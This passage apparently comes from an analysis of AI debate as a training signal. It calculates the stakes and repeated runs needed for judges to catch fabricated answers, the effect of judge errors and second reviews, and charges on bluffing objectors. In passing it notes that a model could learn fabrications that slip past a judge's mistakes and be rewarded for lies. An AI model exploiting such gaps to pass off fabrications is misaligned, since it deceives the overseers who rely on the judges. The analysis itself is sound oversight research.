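On a blockchain, the chance s of catching a fabrication is close to 1 as long as an honest party can afford to respond, so almost any stake is enough. Under Li and colleagues' sampling protocol, s may be as low as 1/64 for a three-level argument, and the stake must then be 63B. A developer can lower the required stake by running the debate 64 times, with the objector making fresh random choices each time, and taking the stake if any run finds a fault. This raises the chance of catching the fabrication to 1 − (63/64)⁶⁴, or 63.5%, and lowers the required stake to 0.57B.

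These figures are for an objector that challenges every claim. If it challenged only half, the stake would have to be 127B for a single run and about 2.1B for 64 runs.

### When the judge faults an honest claimant

If the judge wrongly faults an honest claimant in 2% of debates, the claimant loses an average of 1.26B in a single run with a stake of 63B, which is more than it could gain by being right. With 64 runs, the stake is far smaller, but there is a 73% chance that the judge wrongly faults the honest claimant at least once.

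A second review can prevent most of these mistakes. Whenever the judge in a run finds a fault, a second judge reviews it, and the claimant forfeits the stake only if both agree. The table assumes that the second judge confirms 90% of true faults. In the rows marked "independent", it also confirms 2% of false ones, while in the last row it repeats half of the first judge's mistakes. The final column gives the largest stake at which an honest claimant would still rather answer than decline, assuming that a true answer earns B if it survives.

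| Procedure | Smallest stake that deters fabrication | Chance that an honest claimant forfeits it | Average cost to an honest claimant | Largest stake at which an honest answer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 63B | 2% | 1.26B | 49B |
| 64 runs | 0.57B | 73% | 0.42B | 0.38B |
| One run, independent review | 70B | 0.04% | 0.03B | 2,499B |
| 64 runs, independent review | 0.68B | 2.5% | 0.02B | 39B |
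| 64 runs, review repeats half the mistakes | 0.68B | 47% | 0.32B | 1.1B |

Without a second review, any stake large enough to deter fabrication also drives away honest claimants. The first two rows somewhat overstate this problem, because a judge who makes random mistakes will also fault some fabrications for the wrong reason. If this also happens 2% of the time, a single run faults 3.5% of fabrications, and any stake between 27B and 49B would deter fabrication without driving away honest claimants. But a developer could rely on this only if it knew the judge's error rate and was sure that claimants hadn't learned to write fabrications that don't trigger these mistakes.

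Second reviews add little work. An honest claimant triggers an average of 1.28 in 64 runs, so the judges make about 65 decisions instead of 64. Adding runs without second reviews is much less efficient. Over 64 runs, fabrications would average 2.3 faults and honest answers 1.3, so a developer who relied on counting faults would need about 1,200 runs to tell them apart with a 5% error rate on each side.

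The reviewer shouldn't be a copy of the first judge, since copies tend to share mistakes. Similarly, the 64 runs may not be independent, because the judge may keep making the same mistake even though the objector's choices vary.

### A stake for objections

Charging objectors is harder to get right. Suppose an objector gains B if the judge accepts its objection and loses K if the judge rejects it. Against a true answer, it wins 2% of the time, so it has no incentive to bluff if K is at least 0.020B. Against a fabrication, an objector that picks a sub-claim at random wins about 3.5% of the time, including cases where the judge finds fault by mistake. It will keep checking only if K is below 0.037B.

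A charge can work, but only within a narrow range that depends on the judge's error rate. If the judge accepted 10% of false objections, the charge K would have to be between 0.111B and 0.129B. A charge of 0.03B, which worked before, would leave bluffing profitable. Second reviews and word limits restrain false objections without the risk of silencing honest objectors.

### Why debaters aren't like litigants

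Under the English rule, the loser of a lawsuit reimburses the winner's legal fees. Moving score from one debater to the other doesn't reimburse anyone, because the developer has paid for both sides' computation. Unlike a court, the developer therefore doesn't have to work out how much effort a false claim caused, and can choose the charge purely for its effect on training.

Debaters also have no wealth to run out of. An attacker on a blockchain can bankrupt a defender with false claims, but in training the developer decides how many debates take place. An honest debater also loses no interest by staking score, whereas someone who locks up 3,600 ETH gives up what it could have earned elsewhere. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing honest party service fees in Arbitrum BoLD* describes a fee that the foundation pays honest proposers to make up for this loss. The developer's budget can still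 run out, since 64 runs cost about 64 times as much as one and nobody else will pay for them.

More runs with a smaller stake give the model a much steadier signal than one run with an enormous stake. A developer could save this money by using the single run, since a model can't go bankrupt, and the average in the third row of the table looks fine. But with one run and a second review, the judges catch only one fabrication in 71. If a training batch contained 50 fabrications, there would be a 49% chance that the judges caught none of them, and the model would learn from 50 rewarded lies. Then a single penalty of 70B would push hard in the other direction, and occasionally that penalty would fall on an honest answer.

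If the model has to give an answer and the judge faults false answers more often than true ones, true answers score better on average at any stake, even zero. Raising the stake widens the gap between the averages, but it also widens the random variation by the same proportion, so the model finds it no easier to learn which kind of answer scores better.

The stake matters when the model can decline to answer and score zero. With 64 runs and an independent review, a stake of 0.68B is just enough to make pure invention pointless, but a model with even a slight chance of being right should still answer. At a stake of 3B, it should answer only if it is more than about 61% sure. Such a stake would be most useful against claims made without regard to truth, because it gives the model a reason to find out how likely it is to be right before it answers.
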